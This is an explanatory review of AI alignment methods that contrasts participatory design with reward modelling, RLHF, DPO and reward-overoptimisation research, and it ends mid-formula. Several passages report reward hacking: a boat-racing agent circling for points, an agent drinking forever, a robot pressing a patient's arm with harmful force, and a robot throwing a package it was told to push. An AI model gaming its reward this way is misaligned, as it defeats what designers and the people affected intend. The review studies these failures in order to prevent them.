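# Participatory design and formal reward modelling as ways to align AI: how each works, what each gives up, and how they can be combined

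## Two ways to find out what an AI system should do

AI alignment means making an AI system's behaviour fit what people intend or value. Researchers have two broad ways of finding out what that is. Machine-learning researchers mostly state the goal formally, as a function that assigns a number to each thing the system might do, and then train the system to increase that number. Researchers in human-computer interaction, the field that studies how people use computers, more often consult the people who use a system or are affected by it. In participatory design, which began in Scandinavian workplaces in the 1970s, those people also help decide what the system should do.

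Suppose a household has an AI assistant that orders its groceries every week. The assistant's *policy* is the rule that turns the information it has (past orders, a message from one of the parents, what the shop has in stock) into an order. In current systems, that rule is usually a trained model rather than one written by hand. A *reward function* gives each possible basket a number, and training adjusts the policy until its baskets score well. Designers can write the reward function themselves, but if they choose "number of items minus total price", the assistant will order many cheap items, such as stock cubes, whether or not the household needs them.

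They can also try to learn the function from the household through *elicitation*, which is any procedure that gets people to express what they want or why. A parent could type a list. The assistant could show the family two baskets and ask which is better. A researcher could spend an evening in the kitchen while the family cooks. These methods may well give different answers. The parent might list cheap, healthy food, while the family might pick the basket with crisps in it. In the kitchen, the researcher might learn that the father went hungry as a child and cannot bear an empty cupboard.

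### Instructions, preferences and values

The list is an instruction, the choice of crisps shows a preference, and the full cupboard points to a value. Researchers often conflate the three. *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) distinguishes them in a longer series of possible goals for an AI system, which also includes a person's intentions, the preferences they would have if rational and well informed, and their interests.

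An instruction is what a person tells the system to do. Its weakness is that the system can follow it too literally. King Midas got exactly what he asked for when everything he touched turned to gold. In Gabriel's modern example, an artificial agent trained to maximise its score in the boat-racing game CoastRunners went in circles collecting points and never finished the race.

A preference is a ranking of one option over another, and a *revealed* preference is one that an observer infers from a person's behaviour. Revealed preferences are appealing largely because data on them are plentiful. Gabriel gives three reasons not to treat them as decisive: people prefer things that harm them, they have preferences about how other people should live, and they learn to want less when they have had little. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) makes the same point with the example of a person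 who clicks on a link without benefiting from it or showing anything about their values.

"Value" is harder to define. In *Value Sensitive Design and Information Systems*, Friedman, Kahn and Borning define a value as whatever a person or group considers important in life, with examples ranging from friendship to morning tea. Gabriel uses the word in a narrower, moral sense, in which a system aligned with values does what it ought to do, as defined by an individual or a society. The father's cupboard counts as a value in the broad sense but probably not in the narrow one.

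*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) argues that people construct their preferences from values, norms and reasons, so a preference is evidence about a value and should not itself be the target of alignment. That seems right for the crisps example. The evidence can be weak, though, because people can make the same choice for many different reasons.

Asking people directly for their values can still leave it unclear what an AI system should do. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale, 2026) analysed short written answers from 1,500 people in 75 countries about how an AI model should behave. Truthfulness was the most common request, at 49%, but some of those people meant claims with sources, others meant expert opinion, and some wanted unpopular views included. The answers averaged 40 words and two human coders agreed only moderately on how to classify them,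 so the percentages are rough and less reliable than the finding that people meant different things by truthfulness.

### From expected utility to reward modelling

The formal approach has its roots in decision theory, which describes rational choice as a calculation. Give each outcome a number, its utility; weight the number by how likely the outcome is; choose the action with the highest total. Reinforcement learning applies a similar idea to machines. An agent acts, receives a numerical reward and adjusts its behaviour by trial and error. Its policy, usually written π, takes the history of what the agent has done and observed so far and returns a probability for each possible next action. In a common version, training looks for the π with the highest expected value of

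r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

where r₁, r₂ and so on are the rewards at successive steps and γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less.

A video game has a score that can serve as r, but grocery shopping and most other work that people would like a machine to do have no such score. One response is inverse reinforcement learning, which Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell described in 2000. The system watches behaviour and infers the reward function that would make that behaviour optimal. But as Gabriel explains, many different reward functions fit the same behaviour, and choosing among them requires contestable assumptions about how rational people are.

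*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) combined these strands into a research programme that became influential on the formal side. It defined the problem as creating agents that behave in accordance with the user's intentions, and split it into two processes that run at the same time. In the first, the user gives feedback on what the agent does, and a *reward model* learns from it to predict what the user would approve of. In the second, the agent trains by reinforcement learning against the reward model's scores. If the agent finds a loophole during training, the user can mark it down and the reward model can learn from the correction. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), on which most large developers now rely heavily, follows this pattern, usually with people's choices between two outputs as the feedback.

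Reward modelling separates what to achieve from how to achieve it. The user does not have to judge every action, and engineers can examine the objective separately from the behaviour. They can also train a more capable agent with the same reward model. Leike and colleagues wanted a method that would keep working as agents surpassed human ability, with little expense or loss of performance, and that would be good enough in practice without solving every safety problem.

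They acknowledged two assumptions: that a model can learn a user's intentions accurately enough from data, and that, for many tasks, judging a result is easier than producing it. Where judging is also hard, they proposed that agents already trained on simpler tasks help the user. For example, a user training an agent to write novels wouldn't want to read a whole novel for each draft, so other agents would summarise the plot and check the prose. They left open whether small errors would accumulate along a chain of such agents.

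They also offered a short argument that a suitable reward function must exist. Let H be the set of all histories in which the agent behaves as it should. If H is not empty, a function that rewards the agent only when its history belongs to H is suitable. In principle, then, a reward function can express any standard that someone could apply to a complete record of behaviour. But the argument assumes H is already known, and the participatory tradition starts with the question of which histories belong in it.

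### From the repair shop to the web browser

In the early 1970s, the Norwegian computer scientist Kristen Nygaard began working with the Iron and Metalworkers Union to give its members more influence over the computer systems being introduced in their workplaces. *Participatory Design* (Kuhn and Winograd, 1996) traces the field to this collaboration, which led to a national agreement giving unions rights in decisions about new workplace technology.

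The Swedish DEMOS project, one of its successors, sent researchers in the second half of the 1970s to a locomotive repair shop where the union objected to a new computer-based planning system. The dispute was at first about how much time the system allowed for each task. After working together, the researchers and union members concluded that the real issue was the system's assumptions that the work could be deskilled and that planning belonged to management alone. The union then ran its own study of production and drew up principles for bargaining. If someone had asked the workers to choose between two sets of task times, they could have answered, but their choice would not have revealed the problem with those assumptions.

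The best-known project, UTOPIA, ran from 1981 to 1986. *Designing Democracy* (Lundin, 2011) describes a team of about fifteen people from computer science and from unions that represented some 120,000 printers, typographers and other graphic workers. The team set out to design page make-up and image-processing tools that would preserve the workers' skills. Specifications based on interviews worked poorly, because much of what a typographer knows, such as how to tell when a page looks right, is tacit. The team did better once workers could act out a day's work with crude mock-ups of the equipment.

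In 1983 UTOPIA published requirement specifications that unions used in negotiations, and its ideas influenced a system that several newspapers tested. The wider reform its researchers hoped for did not happen, which they blamed on a lack of cooperation among unions. Lundin cites an observer who noted in 1990 that Swedish graphic workers had kept their occupations to a much greater extent than those in English-speaking countries. UTOPIA accounts for little of that difference, since Sweden also had powerful unions, a 1976 law on codetermination and a state-funded research centre devoted to working life.

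In these early projects, participation gave users power over the design as well as giving designers information. Pelle Ehn, who led UTOPIA, grounds this line of work in "a strong commitment to the idea of industrial democracy" (Ehn, in *Scandinavian Design*). Kuhn and Winograd describe four measures of participation that Tom Erickson of Apple proposed in 1994: how directly users interact with designers, how long they are involved, how much of the system their participation covers, and how much control they have over decisions. The early projects were high on all four, whereas a person paid to pick the better of two chatbot answers is low on each, even if the resulting data is good.

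Value-sensitive design, which Batya Friedman introduced in the 1990s, came from computing research and had no union backing. Its practitioners analyse the values at stake, study the people concerned and examine the technology, going back and forth between the three. They also consider *indirect stakeholders*, people who are affected by a system but never use it.

Friedman's group tried it on browser cookies, the small files that websites store on a visitor's computer. They began with criteria for informed consent, including disclosure, comprehension and a real chance to refuse, and found that browsers in 1999 still did not meet them. They then built new cookie controls for the Mozilla browser. Testing these controls led the group to add minimal distraction to the criteria, because people who face too many requests for consent stop reading them.

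Value-sensitive design is not always participatory. Liao and Muller (2019), in *Enabling Value Sensitive AI Systems through Participatory Design Fictions*, note that an early version recommended twelve values drawn from ethical theory, and that critics found the list biased towards Western, liberal values. Later practitioners put more effort into finding out what stakeholders themselves value.

### Choosing a target and pursuing it

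Researchers who use formal reward modelling want a target that a computer can optimise, that engineers can test, and that can govern millions of interactions nobody will look at. In the participatory tradition, *Co-Constructing Alignment* (Arzberger, Liscio and colleagues, 2026) calls for users to act as "agents, not merely sources of data", with a continuing say in how a system behaves towards them.

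Much of the apparent disagreement goes away once we separate how to pursue a target from what the target should be and who sets it. Leike and colleagues made this distinction themselves. Their paper deals with one agent and one user, and they put outside its scope whose preferences an agent should follow and how to trade one person's against another's. *The Challenge of Value Alignment* (2021) describes the same focus on a single human operator across alignment research. In the grocery example, a reward model could learn one parent's tastes very well without settling the family's argument about crisps.

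The Scandinavian participatory projects have the opposite gap, because they never had to work out how to turn a specification into a score. UTOPIA's specifications went to union negotiators and system designers, who could read a sentence about the quality of work and use judgement in applying it. Training by reinforcement learning needs a score for each output, so a person or another model has to translate that sentence into scores.

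Gabriel doubts the "simple thesis", a version of the idea that communities can choose the values and leave engineers to build them in. Reinforcement learning maximises a total, which suits moral theories that also maximise a total, such as utilitarianism. A right, by contrast, rules out certain treatment of a person however large the benefit to others. The argument from H suggests that a reward function could in principle express such a limit, but Gabriel worries that in practice an agent that learns by optimising may not respect it reliably. If so, choosing the method narrows the range of values before anyone has consulted the public.

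The two sides do conflict on one point. Leike and colleagues assume that a user has intentions which a model can learn, given enough feedback. Arzberger and colleagues hold that context and experience shape what people value, and that people often recognise what matters only when a system gets it wrong. If they are right, a reward model trained before release is fitted to values that keep changing. Leike and colleagues' 2018 proposal keeps the user involved throughout training, which helps somewhat, but the user only judges behaviour and stops when training ends. Arzberger and colleagues' evidence is slim, since it comes from workshops with 12 participants, recruited through academic networks, who imagined new controls but did not test them on a working model. It shows that some users want a larger role, but not that giving them one produces better behaviour.

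### Two literatures that seldom meet

The two communities have mostly worked apart. *Towards Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (Shen, Knearem and colleagues, 2024) reports on 411 publications, selected from 34,213 and coded by a team of 13 researchers. Nearly all of the 411 were published between January 2019 and January 2024. The paper uses "bidirectional" to mean that alignment includes both fitting AI to people and helping people to understand, criticise and adapt to AI.

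The two fields differ most clearly in how they use human input. Machine learning and language technology researchers rely mainly on numbers and text, especially ratings and rankings, which they turn into training data. Human-computer interaction researchers rarely study ratings and rankings. They collect a wider range of signals, including sketches and location, to understand the people who gave them, but these richer signals seldom reach model training. Shen and colleagues also found far more work on automatic evaluation than on evaluation involving people, and no papers in their sample on certain values, including loyalty and protecting the environment.

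The sample leaves out most work from outside computing and stops in early 2024, so it doesn't show how wide the gap is now. There has since been some effort to bring the disciplines together. *Human-AI Interaction Alignment* (Shen and Pataranutaporn, 2025) announced a further workshop for this purpose, after two earlier meetings that year. But papers still tend to leave the target vague. *Structuring the Space of Sociotechnical Alignment* (Dönmez and Falenska, 2026) examined 281 language-technology papers from 2022 to 2025 on socially desirable AI behaviour. Annotators used the label "underspecified" most often when judging from titles and abstracts what each paper aimed to align.

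Researchers proposed combining the two approaches before the current generation of chatbots. For a 2019 paper, Liao and Muller gave people the opening of a story about a couple choosing the personality and other attributes of a robot nanny, and asked them to finish it. They suggested that researchers could identify the values at stake in such stories and encode them as constraints, or use the stories to write better scenarios from which a model could learn people's choices. Their early trials involved six individual volunteers and a short group workshop, and they left the work of getting from stories to a trained model for later research.

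## Writing a reward function from stated goals

Engineers who write a reward by hand usually pick a few quantities, take a weighted sum, and adjust the weights until the trained system behaves acceptably. Shi and Knox (2026), in *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions*, propose a more orderly procedure for people with no expertise in reinforcement learning. The designer starts from a description of the task in ordinary language, identifies the basic goals behind it, and chooses a way to measure each one. An algorithm then drops redundant measurements, and someone compares hypothetical outcomes to set the weights. The paper's examples come from driving. It contains proofs and algorithms but no experiment, so it is still unknown how well the procedure works with real people.

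### Asking why

The designer lists everything the task seems to involve and asks why each item matters. When the task is driving, for example, avoiding traffic matters because it saves time, avoiding tolls because it saves money, and driving smoothly because it spares the passenger discomfort. The designer keeps asking until the remaining goals cover the whole list. Shi and Knox take the idea from the work on decision-making of Ralph Keeney, who recommends deciding what one values before looking at the available options.

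Writing a reward function from stated goals requires separating ends from means. If avoiding traffic earns a reward of its own, the car may take a long detour on empty roads. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, give an example in which an agent must pass through an unpleasant stage, where it loses 1 point per step, to reach a large prize. After each prize, it faces a long wait before it can try again. If the designer gives even a small reward for reaching the unpleasant stage, because it leads to the prize, the agent earns the most reward by staying there permanently. Under the true reward function, no strategy does worse. They built the example to show the problem, but the two features that cause it are fairly common: a prize that is hard to revisit and an intermediate stage that is easy to stay in.

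Published reward functions often reward the means of achieving a goal instead of the goal itself. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) reviewed 19 papers on self-driving cars and found this problem in at least 13. One reward function penalised changing lanes, which would discourage a car from moving away from an erratic driver.

Asking why is already a kind of interview, and the answers depend on who is asked. A commuter might say that smooth driving lets her read. A passenger recovering from surgery might say that braking hurts, and a cyclist beside the car would name different goals. Shi and Knox do not say whom to ask or how to probe a vague answer, and their only rule for stopping is that the basic goals cover the original ones "satisfactorily".

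### Finding something to measure

Training needs numbers, so each basic goal needs at least one variable that a computer can record. Shi and Knox give these examples:

| Stated goals | Basic goal | Variable |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid traffic, avoid construction | Minimise time | Trip duration in seconds |
| Avoid tolls, take fuel-efficient routes | Minimise cost | Trip cost in dollars |
| Drive safely | Minimise collisions | Peak acceleration, or jerk (how abruptly acceleration changes) |
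| Drive smoothly | Minimise passenger discomfort | Passenger satisfaction, as a single number |

The last row is weak because "passenger satisfaction" only renames the goal. The company can measure duration with a clock and read the cost from a receipt, but it still needs a way to get a number for satisfaction from a passenger. It could ask for a rating after each trip, but a car that trains in a simulator has no passengers. Shi and Knox suggest splitting such a goal into more concrete parts, substituting a cause that the computer can observe during training, or using several variables at once so that they are hard to game together.

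Jerk is an obvious substitute for comfort, since abrupt movements tend to make passengers uncomfortable. But a passenger can be miserable on a smooth ride because the car is following a lorry too closely or has taken an unlit road that frightens her at night. A jolt that one person barely notices may also be painful for someone with an injured back.

The next step removes redundant variables. The designer draws a causal graph, with an arrow from each variable to those it affects, and assigns each variable a measurement cost. A variable is covered if the designer selects it, or if it has causes in the graph and all of them are covered. A standard algorithm finds the selection with the lowest total cost that covers every variable of interest. Suppose jerk and cabin temperature are the only causes of discomfort in the graph. If measuring discomfort with a passenger survey costs 10 and measuring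 its two causes with sensors costs 3 in total, the algorithm keeps the sensors and drops the survey.

That saves money if the graph is complete. If fear of the unlit road is missing from it, only the survey would have picked that up. The rule can also fail with a graph that looks reasonable. Shi and Knox note that trip time and collisions affect each other, and they would keep only the arrow from time to collisions. If no other arrow led to collisions, selecting trip time would count as covering them, and the reward could leave them out altogether. More generally, replacing an outcome with its causes brings back some of the means that the "why" questions were supposed to remove.

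### Setting the weights

Let x be the list of measurements from one trip, with signs chosen so that larger is better, and w the list of weights. The reward is then

R(x) = w·x = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

The reward for the car journey can be a weighted sum of minutes, dollars and a discomfort rating from 0 to 10, each with a minus sign. We leave aside for now how to obtain the rating. Doubling every weight leaves the ranking of trips unchanged, so only the ratios matter and the weight on a dollar can be set to 1. The two remaining unknowns are *a*, what the rider would pay to save a minute, and *b*, what she would pay to avoid a point of discomfort. If *a* lies between $0 and $1 and *b* between $0 and $4, the possible pairs of weights fill a rectangle when plotted.

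The rider first chooses between two equally comfortable trips, one of 30 minutes for $12 and one of 40 minutes for $7. She picks the faster one, so saving ten minutes is worth at least $5 to her. This means *a* is at least $0.50, which rules out half the rectangle. Next she chooses between two 30-minute trips, one for $10 with a discomfort of 6 and one for $16 with a discomfort of 3. She picks the cheaper one, so avoiding three points of discomfort is worth at most $6 to her. This means *b* is at most $2, and a quarter of the rectangle remains. In the third question, both trips cost $10, but one takes 30 minutes with a discomfort of 5 and the other takes 34 minutes with a discomfort of 2. She picks the slower one, so 3*b* is at least 4*a*. This cuts the remaining area diagonally and leaves an eighth of the original rectangle.

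Weights of $0.70 a minute and $1.50 a point fit all three answers, but so do $0.50 and $2, or $1 and $1.40. The last two pairs can rank new trips differently. If a trip takes 10 minutes longer and is 4 points more comfortable, weights of $0.50 and $2 make it the better choice, because the added comfort is worth $8 and the added time costs $5. Weights of $1 and $1.40 make it the worse choice, because the comfort is worth $5.60 and the time costs $10. More questions would show which pair is closer.

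With more variables, the space of possible weights has more dimensions, but each answer works the same way. If the rider prefers trip A to trip B, then w·(x_A − x_B) ≥ 0, which rules out every set of weights on the other side of the boundary. To choose the next question, Shi and Knox's method finds a central point in the remaining region, puts a new boundary through it, and invents two trips whose differences define that boundary.

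This takes O(n log κ) questions, where n is the number of variables and κ rises with the precision required. Doubling the number of variables slightly more than doubles the number of questions, while making the weights ten times as precise adds a fixed number of questions per variable. The notation omits a constant factor, so a designer cannot use it to work out whether three variables need ten questions or fifty.

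Shi and Knox also point out that the answers can never contradict each other, because every question divides the set of weights that are still possible, and either answer leaves some of them. This means that if the rider misreads a question, the method discards her true weights and no later answer will expose the mistake. The formula also treats every minute alike, though the minute that makes her miss a flight matters far more than the one before it. Designers can deal with that by adding a variable for missed flights, but only if they anticipate the problem.

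### Reward hacking

Reward hacking happens when an agent finds an effective but unintended way to obtain reward. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) divides it into two overlapping kinds. In the first, the reward is flawed, as it was for the boat-racing agent that went in circles. In the second, the reward may be reasonable, but the agent exploits a bug or an omission in the training environment. Knox and colleagues dislike the term because it implies the agent is at fault for correctly optimising the reward its designers wrote.

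Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked when an imperfect reward, or proxy, is safe to optimise. They call a proxy *hackable* if switching from some policy to another would raise the proxy but lower the true reward. For example, suppose a robot can clean any combination of an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 point to its owner. A proxy that rewards only the attic and bedroom is unhackable, because no choice of rooms scores higher than another on the proxy but lower for the owner. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning just the attic above cleaning the other two rooms, which together are worth more to the owner.

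Their main result is that such safe simplifications disappear once the agent can choose among all policies, including those that act partly at random. A proxy is then unhackable only if it ranks every policy exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards is constant and so scores every policy the same. Expected reward is a weighted sum of how often the agent does each thing, so if the two rewards weight those things in different proportions, some small change in behaviour raises one sum and lowers the other. This holds even if the agent is limited to policies that score nearly the maximum. If the agent chooses from a finite list of policies, however, there is always an unhackable proxy that doesn't match the true ranking.

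The car journey shows how strict this definition is. Suppose the rider's true value for a minute is $0.60 and the fitted weight is $0.70. A route that saves 10 minutes and costs an extra $6.50 gains 50 cents by the fitted reward and loses 50 cents by the true one. That makes the fitted reward hackable, though few riders would mind losing 50 cents. Skalse and colleagues concede that their definition is arguably too strict, and that a hackable reward is far from certain to lead to hacking in practice. The theorem rules out a general guarantee of safety but gives no estimate of the harm to expect. Small errors in the weights will often be tolerable, as here. Leaving out something people care about is more dangerous, because the agent can then sacrifice any amount of it for a tiny gain elsewhere. Rewards that a model learns from people's choices carry a related danger, overoptimisation.

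### How designers have done it in practice

For years the usual method was trial and error. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) reports a survey of 24 practitioners, 92% of whom said they had used it for their most recent reward function. The same researchers watched 30 people with training in reinforcement learning, mostly graduate students, design a reward function for a small grid world with food in one corner and water in another. The agent can eat only when it is not thirsty, and its goal is to spend as many of 200 steps as possible without hunger. Participants set four reward values, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

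A reward of 1 for every step without hunger and 0 otherwise would have worked, but nearly all participants added hints, and 53% submitted a reward that encoded the wrong behaviour in at least one layout of the grid. One participant gave 0.3 points for each step when the agent was hungry but not thirsty, reasoning that this was better than being both. The best strategy under that reward is to stand at the water and drink forever. Most participants (83%) reasoned this way, judging each state on its own and forgetting that the agent adds up rewards over time.

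Many also overfitted, tuning the reward to one learning algorithm or its settings. Of the 22 who tried several rewards and submitted one that worked at least in the easy layouts, 15 had tried but not submitted a reward that did much better with at least one of three standard algorithms. The study covers a single toy task, but if trained people get four numbers wrong, rewards with more numbers are unlikely to be safer. Booth and colleagues take the result as support for an earlier paper by Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017). *Inverse Reward Design* proposes that the agent treat a written reward as evidence of what the designer wants, based on the situations the designer had in mind, and act cautiously in others.

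In *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025) tried to give designers better feedback. Their Trajectory Alignment Coefficient measures how far a reward agrees with a person's ranking of outcomes. Without ties, it is the number of pairs that the reward and the person rank the same way, minus the number they rank oppositely, divided by the total. It runs from −1 to 1. Take four outcomes for a car: arriving safely, staying parked, crashing, and a gamble with a 90% chance of arriving and a 10% chance of crashing. If arriving earns 10, parking 0 and crashing −50, the gamble is worth 4 on average, so the reward ranks it above staying parked, whereas a sensible person would rank it below. The reward gets the other five pairs right, so the coefficient is (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67.

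Muslimani and colleagues tested the coefficient on 11 practitioners, using the same grid world. Under each of three conditions, every participant repeatedly chose which of two rewards better fitted an expert's ranking of 12 sample runs. When they saw only the rewards and the ranking, they chose the one that trained the better agent 65% of the time. This rose to 93% when they also had the coefficient, and to 95% when a chart was added. Their ratings of mental workload on a 7-point scale fell from 3.19 to 1.96 with the coefficient and 1.83 with the chart as well. They also took less time on average, but the difference was not statistically significant, and the times did not include producing the ranking.

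However, the researchers generated the ranking from the task's own scoring rule, not from human experts. The study therefore shows that the coefficient helps engineers match a ranking that is already correct, but not that people can supply such a ranking.

In a follow-up closer to real design work, *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) asked 11 practitioners to set eight weights from scratch for a simulated lunar lander. This time, one of the researchers judged 148 pairs of video clips by eye. Agents trained on the resulting rewards landed on the pad 63% of the time when the designer had seen the coefficient and 20% of the time when the designer had not. With five or six people in each group, both figures are very uncertain. Even with the coefficient, participants adjusted their weights 44 times on average, so the researchers had a computer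 fit the weights instead.

Language models now do much of this work, writing reward code and revising it after each round of training. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compares several such systems and reports that their rewards typically score far higher on benchmarks than those people write. Most of the rewards are still weighted sums. High scores can also hide bad behaviour. One simulated robot did well at scratching a patient's itch but at one point pressed on the arm with over 3 kilonewtons, enough to cause severe pain. In *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning*, Lee, Subramanian and colleagues (2026) found that an earlier system, Eureka, taught a humanoid robot to deliver a package by throwing it when the instruction was to push it. Their own system fixed this by having a model criticise videos of the robot. But video does not show contact force, and people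 may disagree about what it does show. Two people who rated clips for *A Bird's-Eye View* agreed much less on whether a movement looked natural (a correlation of 0.54) than on whether the robot had finished the task (0.83). Naturalness is hard to put into a reward for much the same reason that passenger discomfort is.

### What a formula makes easy to check

A major advantage of an explicit reward is that anyone can test it with arithmetic before training anything. The reward for the car journey subtracts the trip's cost, plus $0.70 for each minute and $1.50 for each point of discomfort. A normal 30-minute trip that costs $10 and has a discomfort of 5 scores −38.5. A trip that costs $4 and ends in a crash after 10 minutes, with the maximum discomfort of 10, scores −26. The crash scores higher than the normal trip, and staying home scores higher than both, at 0, so the formula needs terms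 for arriving and for collisions.

Knox and colleagues ran a similar test on nine published reward functions for self-driving cars. Seven gave a higher score to driving halfway and crashing than to staying parked. For each function, they also calculated the crash rate above which parking would score higher than driving. Even the lowest of these rates was 2,000 times their rough estimate for drunk drivers aged 16 and 17. The designers presumably did not intend this, and a few calculations would have revealed it.

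People can also dispute a formula. A passengers' group can read that the company values a minute at 70 cents and object, much as the Scandinavian unions could bargain over a written specification. This is much harder to do with a reward model that has millions of learned parameters.

All of this depends on having the right variables, and fitting the weights cannot show that one is missing. The hypothetical trips differ only in time, cost and discomfort, so the rider has no way to say that she is afraid of the unlit road. The lunar lander researchers assumed that the eight features they supplied were enough. Shi and Knox assume that every basic goal has measurable variables that capture it, and where none exist, they suggest that the designer consider redefining the goal. For the passenger with the injured back, that could mean a reward based on the number of jolts rather than on her pain.

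## Learning a reward from people's choices

In RLHF, people choose between complete outputs, so anything in an output can affect their choice, including details the designer never listed as variables. Suppose someone asks a travel assistant how to get home late at night. Answer A recommends a 20-minute walk that includes an unlit road, and answer B recommends a 35-minute bus ride along the main street. A person who is afraid of the dark picks B, even if the designer never considered street lighting.

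The usual method dates from InstructGPT, a model that OpenAI trained in 2022. Developers start with a base model, which has learned from a huge body of text to predict what comes next. They train it on example questions and answers until it replies to requests instead of continuing them. They then collect people's choices, fit a reward model to them and train the language model against it.

### Collecting comparisons

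For each prompt, the model writes two or more answers and an annotator picks the best. In some interfaces, the annotator also rates how much better it is, on a scale of five or eight points, but developers generally reduce this rating to a simple choice before training, as Lambert explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Because the choice is relative, the annotator can still pick the least wrong answer when all the answers are wrong, and the reward model can learn from that.

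The answers people compare should come from the model in training or a closely related one, because different models write differently. Developers therefore can't simply reuse an old collection, and new data are expensive. Lambert puts a small contract with a data supplier at about $500,000 and warns that teams often have to discard much of what arrives in the first weeks. Many teams avoid the expense by having another AI model make the choices. Outsiders don't know what mix of human and AI judgements went into the latest models, so the term "human feedback" may overstate people's role.

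### Turning choices into scores

The reward model is usually a language model that engineers have modified to output a single number. To fit it, they need a rule that connects scores to choices, and they nearly always use one that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

P(B beats A | x) = exp(r(x, B)) / [exp(r(x, A)) + exp(r(x, B))]

Here x is the prompt, r(x, A) and r(x, B) are the scores of the two answers, and P is the probability that an annotator picks B. P depends only on the gap between the scores, so adding 10 to both leaves it unchanged. If the walk scores 0.2 and the bus 1.2, the gap is 1 and the formula gives a 73% chance that the annotator picks the bus. A gap of 2 gives 88%, and a gap of 0 gives 50%.

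Training looks for scores that make the recorded choices as likely as possible. With M comparisons, it minimises the loss

L = −(1/M) Σ log P(chosen answer beats rejected answer | x)

where Σ adds up the comparisons and log is the natural logarithm. If the annotator picks the bus, that comparison adds −log 0.73, or 0.31, to the sum. If she picks the walk, it adds −log 0.27, or 1.31. Each comparison pushes the two scores apart with a force of 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the actual choice. A choice that the model expected therefore changes the scores only a little (0.27 here), while a surprising one changes them a lot (0.73).

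If 100 annotators see this pair and 73 pick the bus, the best-fitting gap is almost exactly 1. If they split 50–50, the best-fitting gap is 0, whether they are all indifferent or half feel strongly each way. Averaging over people who disagree is a problem, but even one person's choices may not fit the formula. Someone might prefer the bus to the walk, the walk to a taxi, and the taxi to the bus, and no three scores can reproduce that cycle. The RLHF Book's *Lecture 8* lists such cycles among the known difficulties, along with preferences that drift during labelling or depend on how the question is framed.

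### Training the policy

In the last stage, the language model becomes the policy π. Training maximises its average score minus a penalty for drifting away from the model it started as, which Lambert covers in *Lecture 10* of a course on the subject. In symbols, the objective is

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

where E is the average over prompts x and the answers y that the policy writes, π₀ is the starting model, and β sets the strength of the penalty. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far apart the two models are. It is the average, over the policy's answers, of log(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)), where π(y|x) is the probability that the policy gives answer y to prompt x. If the two models behave identically, it is zero.

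The best policy under this objective multiplies each answer's original probability by exp(r(x, y)/β), then rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose the starting model recommends the walk 80% of the time and the bus 20% of the time. The trained model recommends the bus about 40% of the time with β = 1, 65% with β = 0.5, and 93% with β = 0.25. In practice, a model can write far too many different answers for anyone to calculate this policy directly, so reinforcement learning approximates it.

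The penalty is used because the reward model is most reliable on answers like those annotators compared. But it makes the result depend on the starting model's tendencies as well as on people's choices. If the starting model never suggests phoning a friend for a lift, the best policy never will either, however highly the reward model would score that suggestion.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses the same formula in reverse, to calculate the reward from the best policy. The reward is β · log(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)) plus a term that is the same for every answer to a prompt, which cancels when two answers are compared. Engineers put this expression into the Bradley–Terry formula and train the language model directly on the comparisons, with no separate reward model. DPO is simpler to run, but it learns from the same kind of choices and inherits most of their limits.

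### Overoptimisation

Suppose annotators liked answers that mentioned good lighting, and the reward model learned to give extra points for the words "well lit". A policy trained against it for long enough may describe every street as well lit, including streets it has no information about. Its score rises while its advice gets worse, a problem called overoptimisation. Lambert calls a reward model's accuracy "a proxy for a proxy", because the model approximates data that only partly capture what people want.

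Measuring the effect directly would take a very large number of human judgements. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) instead used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human annotators. They labelled 100,000 comparisons with it and used most of them to train smaller proxy models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised against each proxy and scored the results with the gold model. As optimisation went on, the gold score first rose and then fell.

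They optimised in two ways, by reinforcement learning and by best-of-n sampling, in which the model writes n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. For best-of-n, the gain in gold score followed the curve

R = d(a − b·d)

where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, and a and b are constants fitted to each proxy. The gain peaks at d = a/2b and is back to zero at twice that distance, where all the optimisation has achieved nothing. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000. Reinforcement learning followed a similar curve, with log d in place of the second d.

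The simplest kind of random error in the proxy would not explain the fall. If a proxy's score is the true score plus independent, bell-shaped noise that varies as much as the true score does, each extra point of proxy score comes with half a point of true score on average, so the true score still rises. The gold score can fall only if the noise follows some other pattern, such as occasional very large errors, or if the proxy is wrong in a more systematic way about the unusual answers that optimisation finds. Gao and colleagues leave both possibilities open.

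Larger proxies and more comparisons both helped, though with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the proxies were little better than chance. In these experiments, the KL penalty worked like stopping training early, and it brought no measurable improvement in the gold score for a given distance from the starting model. Gao and colleagues warn that this may depend on their training settings. Another remedy is to train several reward models and trust an answer only as far as they agree. According to *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026), this can reduce overoptimisation substantially but does not eliminate it, because the models make some of the same mistakes.

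### How much more comparisons can help

Gao and colleagues did not find a clean rule for the effect of more data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, have now proposed one. In their theory, the gain in true reward over the starting model is at most

σ √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

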